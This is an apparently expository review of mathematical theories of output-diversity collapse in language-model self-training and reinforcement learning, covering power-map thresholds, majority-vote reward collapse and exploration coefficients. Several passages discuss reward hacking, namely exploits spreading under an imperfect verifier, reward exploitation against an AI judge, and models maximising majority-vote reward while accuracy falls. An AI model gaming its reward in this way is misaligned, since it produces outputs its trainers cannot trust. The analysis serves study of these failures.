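A uniform distribution stays uniform under this rule. Whether it is stable depends on what happens to a small departure from it. If one state has slightly more than its share 1/N, the power multiplies the excess by α, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − β. After one round the excess is therefore (1 − β)α times what it was. It dies away if that factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold is

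α_c = 1/(1 − β)

which comes to 1.003 for β = 0.003 and 1.11 for β = 0.1. The formula does not contain N. It is exact for ten states or ten thousand.

### The jump and the two classes

Truong and Truong define the order parameter as m = 1 − H/H_max, where H_max = ln N is the entropy of the uniform distribution over N states. It is 0 when all states are equally probable and 1 when a single state has all the probability. For 50 states and β = 0.003, they find that m jumps from 0 to 0.698 at the threshold. Entropy drops from 3.91 to 1.18 nats, and one state ends up with about 82% of the probability.

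Solving the equations independently gives the same jump, so this part of the theory holds. A figure caption in the paper wrongly treats 0.698 as the limit for large N, since the jump is 0.84 with 1,000 states. The error doesn't affect the main claim, because a jump that grows with the number of states is unlikely to be an artifact of having too few.

The paper also considers other kinds of feedback, replacing the power P^α with a general function f. What matters, according to Truong and Truong, is the curvature of f at the uniform distribution. Close to the threshold, an excess x changes in each round by roughly

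(α − α_c)x + bx²

where b is a constant that depends on the curvature. When b is positive, growth speeds up as x increases, and the system runs away to a distant state. The paper calls this Class 1 and assigns it a jump, hysteresis and no warning. With zero curvature the quadratic term is missing, and the system can settle close to where it started. Class 2 therefore has a continuous and reversible transition.

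The distinction is reasonable, but the simulations support it only weakly. Three of the five update rules are meant to show that Class 1 behavior is universal, but they differ only in a constant k that multiplies α in the exponent. Their thresholds of 2.006, 1.003 and 0.502 for k = 0.5, 1 and 2 are the same threshold in different units, so their agreement is unsurprising. For Class 2, the paper gives two values, 0.51 and 0.12, for the exponent that describes how collapse slows near the threshold.

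### Recovery slows before the jump

Truong and Truong argue that early warnings based on entropy are "structurally inapplicable" in Class 1 because critical slowing down belongs to continuous transitions. Their own stability proof contradicts this. As α approaches the threshold, the factor (1 − β)α rises steadily toward 1, so disturbances last longer. The table, calculated for 50 states and β = 0.003, shows how many rounds a small disturbance of the uniform state takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. It also lists any stable collapsed state at the same α.

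| α | Return time (rounds) | Stable collapsed state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | None |
| 0.99 | 77 | None |
| 1 | 333 | None |
| 1.002 | 994 | Top state 69%, entropy 1.84 nats |
| 1.00301 (threshold) | No return | Top state 82%, entropy 1.18 nats |

An experimenter who slowly raised α from 0.9 and occasionally nudged the distribution would see its return time grow a hundredfold before the collapse.

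A system can slow down before it jumps, even if the jump is large. Water at its boiling point need not slow down first, because the liquid is still stable when vapor becomes the favored phase, and a chance bubble can start the change. The power map has no chance events, so its uniform state lasts until it loses stability. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that at such a stability limit the recovery time diverges even though the system then jumps. The same happens in the Curie-Weiss magnet in a reversed field, where the rate of recovery is exactly zero at the field where the magnetization jumps.

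Terminology may have added to the confusion. In a fold bifurcation, a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear, and the system jumps to another state. *Forecasting Bifurcations from Large Perturbation Recoveries in Feedback Ecosystems* equates folds with what physicists call first-order transitions, whereas Truong and Truong class them as second-order and so leave out the best-known cases of a jump with a warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes a steep rise in variance and autocorrelation as a generic property of folds, although the ecological models it presents are exceptions that show no such rise. Some collapses therefore do occur without warning, but a jump alone is not a reason to expect that.

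A weaker version of the claim is defensible, because entropy hardly changes before the threshold. Raising one of the 50 states from 2% to 3% lowers entropy by only 0.002 nats, so a plot of average entropy would look flat while recovery was already very slow. A trainer who starts with α at 1.4 also gets no warning, because the run never passes through the slow region.

### A very narrow range with two stable states

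The paper contains a second contradiction. It proves in one theorem that a collapsed state is stable at the threshold, but states in a remark that just below the threshold the uniform state is the only attractor, meaning the only state the system can settle into. At the threshold, disturbances of the collapsed state shrink by about 1% per round, and a small enough change in α cannot turn that shrinkage into growth, so the collapsed state must survive slightly below the threshold. The hysteresis that the paper claims also requires this, because history can affect where the system settles only if two stable states exist at the same setting.

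Two stable states can coexist only when α is between 1 and 1/(1 − β), a range of 0.003 when β is 0.003. The lower limit is 1 because, for α ≤ 1, the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability falls in every round until all states are equal, so no collapsed state can last. Novelty lowers this ratio by adding the same amount to both probabilities, and raising them to a power of 1 or less does not increase it. For 50 states, the actual range is narrower, from about 1.0013 to 1.0030. At α = 1.002, a distribution in which one state has over 5% and the others share the rest equally will collapse. If that state has less than 5%, the distribution will return to uniform.

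The correction supports the claim of a first-order transition, since the map does have a jump and hysteresis, but it seriously weakens the claim that Class 1 collapse is irreversible. At α = 1 the map only mixes in novelty, and the distance from the uniform distribution shrinks by 0.3% every round, whatever the starting point. The top state would eventually fall from 82% to 3%, though this would take about 1,460 rounds.

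The first version of the paper tested irreversibility by multiplying β by 15 for 50 rounds after a collapse. Entropy rose briefly and then fell again. α stayed above its original threshold throughout, so the uniform state became unstable again once the extra novelty stopped, and even a system with a continuous transition would have collapsed a second time. A test for hysteresis has to bring α back below the threshold and wait.

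Random sampling would make such a narrow range hard to observe. If each round estimated the 50 probabilities from 1,000 samples, the accumulated sampling error at α = 1.002 would be roughly 0.1, about three times the gap between the uniform share of 2% and the 5% at which collapse begins. This error would push the distribution into collapse well before the threshold. The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many samples, much as the mean-field magnet's is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many spins.

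### The small-transformer experiment

Truong and Truong also tested the theory on SmallGPT, a small transformer with 50 states, using eight random seeds per condition. They report an order-parameter jump of 0.747 and an entropy gap of 2.92 nats between the two states, fairly close to the theoretical values of 0.698 and 2.73. The measured thresholds, at four values of β from 0.003 to 0.1, differed from the formula's predictions by about 15%.

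The paper attributes this offset to the small number of states. That explanation fails because N does not appear in the formula, and simulations of the map itself with 50 states agree with the formula to within about half a percent. The offset is also larger than the entire variation the experiment was meant to detect, since the predicted threshold rises by 11%, from 1.003 at β = 0.003 to 1.111 at β = 0.1. The network results therefore give the formula little support, though a constant offset could still preserve the trend.

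The evidence for hysteresis in the network has a similar problem. Truong and Truong report two stable states for values of α between 97% and 100% of α_c, but nine-tenths of that range lies below α = 1, where the map has only the uniform state. The network may have another source of hysteresis, or it may just have been recovering slowly, since the return time is already dozens of rounds at α = 0.98. Only longer runs at each setting would distinguish these explanations.

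The last test measured the time to collapse above the threshold, which theory predicts to be inversely proportional to α − α_c. The fitted exponent for the network was 1.14 ± 0.13, consistent with the predicted value of 1. The fit used four points, from 8% to 20% above the threshold. Truong and Truong excluded the point at 5%, where the runs varied too much, and those at 30% and 40%, where collapse took 2.7 and 4.0 times as long as predicted.

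### From self-training to an external reward

The map most directly describes repeated self-training, in which a model generates data and its successor is trained to reproduce them. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before normalizing. If the successor fits the samples perfectly, one generation is one round of the map with α = 1/T, so a temperature of 0.7 gives α ≈ 1.43. Human-written data added to each generation correspond to novelty in the map.

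Other work on self-training supports the general picture. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that a model trained on its own accumulating output eventually concentrates on a few outputs if T is below 1, and spreads evenly over a set of outputs if T is above 1. At T = 1 it can stay near its original distribution, but only precariously. This matches a threshold of α = 1 when there is no novelty. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports a limit on the share of synthetic data that a training loop can safely contain, which varies by task.

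The map fits the best-known experiment less well. Truong and Truong calibrate it to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), assuming temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9. But Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial sequences at each step and has no sampling temperature. They also showed that finite sampling alone will eventually reduce a discrete distribution to a single state, even when each model fits its data exactly. In the map, this corresponds to a collapse at α = 1 with no novelty, where the power has no effect.

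Sharpening every token also differs from sharpening the whole response. Suppose a response starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and that A has one possible continuation while B has four equally likely ones. Squaring the token probabilities and renormalizing leaves A and B at 0.5 each. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole responses raises A to 0.8, because each response that starts with B is less likely than the one that starts with A. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the exact difference, which depends on how varied the continuations are. So α = 1/T holds for a single choice, but generally not for a full response.

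Reinforcement learning can produce the power map under a particular reward. Tomihari and Sato consider training with a KL penalty of strength λ, where the reward for a response is its log-probability under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to the reference probability raised to the power 1 + 1/λ, so one optimization applies one round of the map without novelty. The feedback compounds only if the trainer makes the new policy the reference and optimizes again. If the reference stays fixed, training sharpens the policy only once, and the effect on entropy varies smoothly with λ.

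With an external reward, by contrast, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/λ), where R is the reward, and then renormalizes (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, 2026). Responses with the same reward get the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also notes. Suppose a model gives one wrong response a probability of 0.6 and two correct ones 0.3 and 0.1. A verifiable reward with a very weak penalty moves the correct responses to 0.75 and 0.25, and entropy settles at 0.56 nats. The power map with α = 2 raises the wrong response to 0.78 in one round, and without novelty its probability eventually approaches 1.

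Real policy-gradient training lies between these two cases, because probable responses tend to have higher advantages. If the advantage equaled a constant c times the log-probability, plus an offset, a natural-gradient step of size η would be exactly the power map with α = 1 + ηc. The map would describe a whole training run only if c stayed fixed. With a verifiable reward, c can't stay fixed, because the advantages vanish once all the sampled responses are correct, and α then returns to 1. Rewards for confidence or for agreement with the majority come closer to the feedback the map requires.

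Novelty is even harder to find in such training. A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model rather than toward a uniform distribution, and an entropy bonus lowers the power α instead of adding a fixed share to every token. Without novelty (β = 0), the threshold is α = 1 and the range with two stable states disappears, so any persistent advantage for probable responses is enough to reduce entropy round after round. The theory also describes the instability of a uniform state, but a model that begins at 0.25 nats per token with a vocabulary of 100,000 is far from uniform. Its order parameter is already 0.98, and it has far less than 2.73 nats to lose.

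Experiments show that the source of the reward matters. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained small language models on mathematics, rewarding either correct answers or responses that the starting model considered likely. With the likelihood reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on a standard benchmark peaked at 63.5% but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With the reward for correct answers, it ended at 66.9%, with no drop from its peak. The failure under the likelihood reward was mostly a drift toward short responses, which have higher likelihoods, since final accuracy was 60.0% when the likelihood calculation ignored the token that ends a response. The power map does not represent this drift.

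## The view that collapse is a collective instability with a critical number of problems

In label-free reinforcement learning, a response earns the reward if it matches the model's own majority answer. Long runs often end with accuracy well below where it began. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, the model would only become more confident in the answers it already preferred, and accuracy would stay roughly the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. It gave 0 as its final answer to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. The correct answers appeared in its reasoning, but every sampled response ended in 0 and so earned the full reward.

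Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this kind of collapse to the weights that all problems share. Training on one problem therefore also changes the answers to the others, and with enough problems a small common bias can dominate. The control parameter in this account is the number of training problems.

### A change between 128 and 512 problems

Ding set out to explain a finding by He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 mathematics problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

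All the runs had the same number of steps, so the model saw each problem more often when the set was smaller: 600 times with 32 problems, about 38 times with 512, and 1.2 times with 16,384. Repeated training on the same problem therefore cannot explain the collapse in the run with 16,384 problems, where it must have spread from problem to problem through the shared weights.

He and colleagues suggest that small sets cause only "localized overfitting". After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They also trained on 32 problems for which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two competition benchmarks improved, so wrong rewards alone do not cause a general collapse. The overfitting explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict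 where the change should occur. The experiment doesn't locate it precisely either, since a gradual increase in risk between 128 and 512 problems would produce much the same results as a threshold.

The effect of dataset size also depends on the source of the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where another model judged the responses, training on only 20% of the data sped up reward exploitation. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge's weaknesses are fixed from the start, whereas a majority vote changes with the policy.

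### A single problem

Ding begins with one problem that has two possible answers, + and −. The policy chooses + with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit. For each update, the trainer samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. The average change in the logit is then proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

In the simplest policy gradient, where the advantage is just the reward, the average update to the logit comes entirely from unanimous groups. Three + answers occur with probability p³ and raise the logit by 1 − p times the step size. Three − answers occur with probability (1 − p)³ and lower it by p times the step size. The effects of groups split two to one cancel, so the average update is the step size times p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p, which equals F. In GRPO, unanimous groups contribute nothing because their advantages are zero, but the average update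 is still proportional to F.

F is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it, so the policy drifts toward the answer it already favors. The drift is fastest at z = ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32, where p is 0.79 and F is 0.096. The drift then fades as the policy becomes certain, and no exploration term opposes it. Ding calls a problem undecided while its logit lies between −1.32 and +1.32. F has a positive slope in this window, and its slope determines how a set of problems responds to a common push.

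### Many problems with a shared parameter

Now suppose there are N such problems, and the logit of problem i is

z(i) = u(i) + λv

The parameter u(i) affects only problem i, while v affects all of them, with strength λ. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or answer format. On average, each logit changes at a rate of

dz(i)/dt = (η/N) F(z(i)) + ηλ²⟨F⟩

where η is the step size, t counts updates and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. The first term is the effect of training on problem i itself, which receives only 1/N of the updates. The second is the effect of the shared parameter, which every problem helps to update, so it does not shrink as N grows.

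Suppose half the problems start at z = 0.5 and the other half at z = −0.5, so that their effects on v cancel. If chance variation in the samples shifts every logit up by 0.1, the two halves move to 0.6 and −0.4, where F is 0.067 and −0.047. The average is +0.010, so v rises and the shift grows. For problems that start at ±2, the same shift puts F at 0.076 and −0.084. The average is −0.004, so the shift shrinks. A shift common to all problems therefore grows when the policy is undecided on them and shrinks when it is confident.

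This is the same kind of feedback as in the Curie-Weiss magnet, with the problems corresponding to the spins and the common shift w = λv to the magnetization. Ding classifies the outcome of a run by the order parameter Φ, the absolute difference between the numbers of problems favoring + and −, divided by N. Φ is 0 when equal numbers of problems favor each answer and 1 when all problems favor the same answer.

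Policy entropy cannot be the order parameter for this transition, because it falls toward zero whether the policy settles on an answer to each problem separately or on the same answer to all of them. The entropy of the answers pooled across problems distinguishes the two outcomes, because it is 0.69 nats if the policy ends at + on half the problems and − on the other half, and zero if it ends at the same answer on all of them.

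### The race that sets the critical number

The instability in Ding's equations is temporary, whereas an unmagnetized magnet below its critical temperature stays unstable until it magnetizes. Training on each problem eventually moves that problem's logit out of the undecided window, so collapse depends on how much the common shift grows before that happens.

1. Let the problems start at ±a. Their own training increases a at a rate of (η/N)F(a).
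2. Meanwhile, a small common shift w grows at a relative rate of ηλ²F′(a), where F′ is the slope of F.
3. Dividing the second rate by the first shows that w grows by a relative amount λ²N F′(a)/F(a) for each unit increase in a.
4. Adding this up from the starting value of a to the edge of the window gives the logarithm of the total growth, Λ = λ²N G, where G = ln[0.096/F(a)].

More problems mean slower training on each one, which gives the shift more time to grow. If it starts with size δ, it can overturn the minority answers once δ exp(Λ) is around 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

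N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

For a starting logit of 0.5, F is 0.058 and G is 0.514. In Ding's simulations, the critical value of Λ is about 2.64. With λ = 0.1, N_c is then 2.64/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 514 problems.

| Problems N | Λ | Predicted growth of a small shift |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.66 | 1.9-fold |
| 514 | 2.64 | 14-fold |
| 2,048 | 10.5 | 37,000-fold |

The last figure only shows that the shift will become large, since the approximation fails once it does.

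The theory explains why a threshold could exist, but its critical number of 514 problems does not explain the change that He and colleagues saw between 128 and 512. That number depends on λ, which Ding set to 0.1 for the simulations and did not measure in a language model. With λ = 0.2, the critical number would be 128.

### How sharp the transition is

The simulations used actual sampling and majority votes, and the initial majority answer was correct for 80% of problems. With λ = 0.1 and starting logits of ±0.5, half the runs collapsed when there were about 536 problems, close to the calculated critical number of 514. In collapsed runs, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

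Increasing λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. The critical number scaled as λ to the power −2.22, compared with −2 if the initial shift δ is held constant. A steeper dependence is expected, because weaker coupling also reduces δ. Batch size affects only δ, and a sixteenfold increase raised the critical number just 2.2-fold, from 355 to 765. Initial confidence mattered much more, with the critical number rising from 189 to 8,740 as the starting logit rose from 0.15 to 1.1. When all problems started at 1.4 or above, no answers changed, even in much longer runs.

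Training choices changed the threshold but not the basic pattern. Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models, raised the threshold about ninefold. Under GRPO, the threshold rose from 548 problems with three samples per problem to 1,557 with sixteen. In language-model experiments by He and colleagues, larger groups of samples led to collapse in fewer steps, which seems to conflict with Ding's result. However, Ding adjusted the step size to keep the drift about equally strong across group sizes. Larger groups normally strengthen the drift, so they could speed up collapse while still raising the threshold.

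The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 over a three- to fourfold increase in N, although Ding describes the transition as sharp. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings ended differently because of sampling noise. If that noise makes the initial shift normally distributed, the probability of collapse should rise from 5% to 95% as Λ goes from about 1.6 to 5.0. That is a threefold increase in N, close to what the simulations show.

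This affects the test of whether the transition narrows as the system grows, as a real phase transition should. The range of Λ over which collapse becomes likely has the same width in larger systems, but its midpoint rises from about 2.4 when the critical number is 60 to 3.6 when it is 5,750. The range therefore narrows relative to its midpoint. The transition becomes sharp in the limit of very weak coupling and very many problems, but it narrows only logarithmically. The rounding in a Curie-Weiss magnet shrinks much faster, as a power of the number of spins.

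### A small transformer

Ding distinguishes two of the ways that training on one problem can affect another in a real network. Shared coupling moves all logits in the same direction, while protective coupling makes the network more confident in whatever answer it already prefers on each problem. If protective coupling is strong enough, the problems leave the undecided window together before a common shift can grow, so collapse does not occur however many problems there are.

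To test this, Ding trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The model trained briefly with correct labels, then with majority-vote rewards alone. At one setting, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, while all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy less certain, increased the total number of collapses across all problem counts from 29 to 34 and then to 37 out of 42 runs.

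A second version of the network removed the shared direction. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so any constant bias toward + canceled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back at the two higher strengths tested, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

None of those 168 runs collapsed, partly because of the design. The subtraction forces the network to give opposite answers to an input and its swapped version, so it cannot answer + to everything. To favor one answer across most of its training problems, it would have to learn them individually. Restoring the bias is a better test, because the network could then either collapse or remain stable.

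The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured each network's couplings and logits before label-free training and used them in the simulation. Across 154 combinations of network settings and problem counts, the simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions did rank the runs well. In a random pair of one collapsed and one stable run, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk 87% of the time. But the predicted risks were too low on average, at 46%, when 71% of runs collapsed.

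Some of these errors occurred because the couplings changed during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07, relative to the problem-specific part, during the first pass through the data. The most serious error involved a network whose G was zero to three decimal places, so a common shift should hardly have grown. The network still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, and changes in its couplings cannot explain this because they were relatively small.

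Ding also tried to prevent collapse with an entropy bonus that rewards a balance of + and − answers across each batch. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it lets the policy become certain about each problem. The theory predicts that a weight of 0.5 is enough to stop a common shift from growing, and in the simulations this kept accuracy at about 78%. In the transformer, none of the 24 runs with a weight of at least 0.5 ended with a single dominant answer, whereas seven of the eight runs without the bonus did.

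Accuracy nevertheless fell to about chance. The network's answers were balanced and confident, but they followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task. According to Ding, the network has other directions that move many problems at once, some toward + and others toward −. When the bonus suppressed the uniform direction, the next strongest became dominant instead. Φ was only about 0.1 in these runs, so neither Φ nor the pooled entropy would have revealed the failure.

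### Evidence from language models

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tested pretrained language models, which Ding did not, using ten-option multiple-choice questions and a majority-vote reward. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. Before training, they measured how an update to each answer's logit would affect the others, then simulated training with those effects held fixed.

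When questions did not share trainable parameters, training converged on the initially most probable answer for 83% of them. When sets of 64 questions shared parameters, the figure was only 68%, close to the predicted 67%. Coupling between questions in a language model can therefore change many final answers, and measurements made before training can predict its average effect. The fixed-coupling assumption probably worked better here than in Ding's transformer because the adapters' effect stayed nearly linear until the outcomes were settled.

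These experiments did not reach the sizes at which He and colleagues observed collapse. They also used single-letter answers without long reasoning, and the predicted probabilities were more reliable for some models than for others. The results support the coupling mechanism, but do not yet support a critical number of problems.

Coupling is harmful only if errors on different problems reinforce one another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that inconsistent errors largely cancel within a batch, which would explain why majority-vote training can resemble training with a verifier. The effects of a common wrong answer add up instead.

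### What carries over to a true verifier

A verifier removes the feedback that creates Ding's threshold. If + is the correct answer, the average update in the same two-answer model is proportional to p(1 − p), so it always pushes toward +, even when the policy favors −. Suppose + is correct for half the problems and − for the other half, and the policy leans toward the correct answers with logits of ±0.5. If all logits shift up by 0.1, the upward push from the first half falls to 0.229 and the downward push from the second rises to 0.240, so the shift shrinks. Such a shift can grow while the policy favors mostly wrong answers, but it shrinks once training has made the correct answers more likely.

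Experiments with verifiable rewards also show a different effect of dataset size. Jin and colleagues found lower entropy with fewer problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, verified training on 20% of the data raised training accuracy faster but left validation accuracy lower. This looks like ordinary overfitting. Hao and colleagues found that the entropy curve differed between mathematics datasets, but that entropy fell smoothly in a standard GRPO run.

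If a problem has several correct solutions, a verifier rewards them equally, so which ones training reinforces depends on which responses happen to be sampled. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, using a formula for the policy that would be optimal for one batch. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 50% and 10%, and wrong responses make up the remaining 40%. A group of eight sampled responses omits the rarer solution 43% of the time. If the group contains five copies of the common solution and three wrong responses, the formula with a KL coefficient of 1 lowers the rarer solution's probability from 10% to 8.6%. With unlimited samples, both correct solutions would become more probable.

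Fan and colleagues argue that shared weights then spread this loss of variety to related problems. They trained a simple classifier on inputs representing Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". It always settled on one of the two labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Meanwhile, its accuracy on untrained Siamese inputs fell, faster the more their features resembled the Persian ones. This shows that coupling can spread an effect from one input to another, but it is weak evidence for a collective collapse. Training never rewarded the label "Siamese", so ordinary generalization from Persian inputs could explain the loss. The theory also covers only one update and a pair of problems, and it has no critical number of problems.

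The sign of the coupling also matters. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that an update can improve success on some prompts and reduce it on others. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) measured these effects in GRPO training across five domains and found that their total was close to zero. This is evidence against strong coupling of a single sign between domains, although large positive and negative effects may be canceling. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) found that coupling was strongest between occurrences of the same token where the model was uncertain. Coupling should therefore weaken as entropy falls, much as problems in Ding's model stop amplifying a common shift once the policy is confident about them.

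An imperfect verifier can bring back a shared direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers an exploit that earns a reward on only some prompts. Whether it spreads depends on how many prompts it is rewarded on, how often the model already tries it on them, and how strongly those prompts are coupled to the others. Coupling can suppress an exploit that goes unrewarded on most prompts and amplify one that is rewarded on most.

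## The view that exploration strength sets the thresholds

In Ding's equations, nothing stops a policy from becoming certain of its answers. Trainers often add a term that resists this, such as an entropy bonus or an extra reward for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, call every such term exploration and ask how strong it must be to prevent collapse. They study a single problem, without the coupling between problems, and use the exploration coefficient as the control parameter. Since trainers choose this coefficient, they can test a predicted threshold directly.

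### The agreement reward and the three regimes

Suppose a problem has n possible answers and the policy gives answer i probability p(i). The agreement reward for a response is the share of the other responses in its group that reached the same answer. That share is p(i) on average, so more probable answers receive higher average rewards. The average reward over all responses is S = Σ p(i)², the chance that two responses agree, and the advantage of answer i is p(i) − S.

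Exploration here pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution, in which every answer has a probability of 1/n. With an ordinary policy gradient and very small steps, each logit changes on average at a rate of

dz(i)/dt = p(i)(p(i) − S) + c(1/n − p(i))

where c is the exploration coefficient. The first term favors answers that are already probable, and the second favors those below 1/n.

Now take a policy whose leading answer has a probability of M, while the others share the rest equally. If each of the others has a probability of y, the gap between the leader's logit and theirs changes at a rate of

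(M − y)(M + y − S − c)

The lead grows when c is below M + y − S and shrinks when c is above it. Since y = (1 − M)/(n − 1), the dividing line simplifies to

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, this value rises from 0.10 at M = 0.1 to a maximum of 0.28 at M = 0.5, then falls to zero as the policy becomes certain. The two numbers separate three regimes:

- When c is below 1/n (0.10), the uniform policy is unstable, and only collapsed policies, in which one answer dominates, are stable.
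- When c is between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) (0.10 and 0.28), both kinds of policy are stable.
- When c is above n/(4(n − 1)), only the uniform policy is stable.

Hwang and Hwang proved that these boundaries also hold when the trailing answers have unequal probabilities. The table applies the formula to ten answers.

| Coefficient c | Leading answer in the collapsed state | Entropy of that state (nats) | Starting policies that collapse |
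|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Any with a leader |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | Any with a leader |
| 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | Leader above 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.06 | Leader above 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.39 | Leader above 0.34 |
| 0.30 | None | None | None |

Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting policy. If the leading answer starts with a probability of 0.3, the coefficient c must exceed 10/9 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.23, to keep that answer from taking over. At c = 0.20 its probability rises to 0.76, and at c = 0.25 it falls to 0.10. Once its probability reaches 0.5, c must exceed 0.28 to dislodge it, so exploration requires the smallest coefficient at the start of training.

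The result is hysteresis. If a trainer slowly lowers c from 0.30, the policy stays uniform until c reaches 0.10, where the leader's probability jumps to 0.90 and entropy drops from 2.30 to 0.54 nats. If the trainer then raises c, the uniform policy returns only at 0.28, where the leader's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1. As in the power map, critical slowing down precedes the jump at 0.10. Under a natural policy gradient, small departures from the uniform policy decay at rate c − 1/n, so the return time grows from 10 units at c = 0.20 to 100 at c = 0.11.

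Exploration of this kind treats all answers alike, so the average update never reverses the order of any two probabilities. If the wrong answer starts out more probable, exploration can stop it from eliminating the correct one, but cannot make the correct one more probable than the wrong one.

### The Potts magnet

The window exists only with three or more answers. With two, both boundaries are at c = 0.5, and as c falls below that, the leading answer's probability rises continuously from 0.5. With three answers, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.375, and with 100 they are 0.01 and 0.25.

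Magnets behave similarly. In the Potts model, each spin can point in any of q directions, and alignment lowers the energy. The transition is continuous when q is two, which is the Curie-Weiss magnet, and first-order when q is three or more (Cuff, Ding and colleagues, 2012, *Glauber Dynamics for the mean-field Potts Model*). When the transition is first-order, an aligned state can persist at temperatures where the disordered state is favored, and the time to escape it grows exponentially with the number of spins. The temperature at which such a leftover state ceases to exist is called a spinodal.

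For an entropy bonus, the correspondence is exact. Hwang and Hwang show that, under the agreement reward, the policy stops changing when

p(i) is proportional to exp(p(i)/c)

which is the mean-field equation of the Potts model with c in the role of temperature. With two answers, it reduces to m = tanh(m/T), where m is the difference between their probabilities and T = 2c. With ten, solving it gives a window from 0.10 to about 0.22, and the ends of the window are the two spinodals.

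The idea that exploration can create or remove stable states is older than language-model training. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied several agents learning to play a game together, each with its own exploration rate. Small changes in these rates could make an equilibrium disappear, and the final outcome depended on the whole history of the rates. Their agents get feedback from the other players, while a policy trained with the agreement reward is in effect playing a coordination game with itself.

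### Before or after the division

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks as responses agree. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that with a majority-vote reward, as the majority grows, the advantages of its supporters approach zero while the penalties for dissenters grow without limit. If seven of eight responses agree, the seven get +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65. An exploration term that isn't divided this way has to overcome the growing penalty, while one that is divided is scaled along with the reward.

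Hwang and Hwang analyze a bonus for rare answers, equal to −ln(N/G) when N of the G responses in a group share an answer. In a group of eight with one dissenter, the dissenter's bonus is 2.08 and everyone else's is 0.13. Suppose the trainer multiplies the bonus by 0.6 and adds it to the reward before the division. The dissenter then totals 1.25 and the others 1.08, so the dissenter has the positive advantage. With a coefficient of 0.45, the totals are 0.94 and 1.06, and the dissenter loses. The division makes the dissenter's advantage either +2.65 or −2.65, however small the difference between the totals. The bonus therefore works like a switch, which flips at

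c = 1/log(G − 1)

where the logarithm is natural. For a group of eight, this is 0.51.

If the trainer adds the same bonus after the division, a coefficient of 0.6 adds only 1.02 to the dissenter's −2.65. Reversing the sign takes a coefficient of 1.55. A policy that is still spread out needs a smaller coefficient because its groups contain more disagreement, so the threshold for preventing collapse is now lower than the threshold for undoing it. The table gives both thresholds for ten answers.

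| Group size G | Bonus before division: either threshold | Bonus after division: to prevent collapse | Bonus after division: to undo collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.95 |

Whether this system shows hysteresis therefore depends on the position of one line of code. These thresholds are less general than the proved boundaries because they come from exact sums for policies with one leading answer and equally likely trailing answers, and the last column relies on the direction of drift near collapse.

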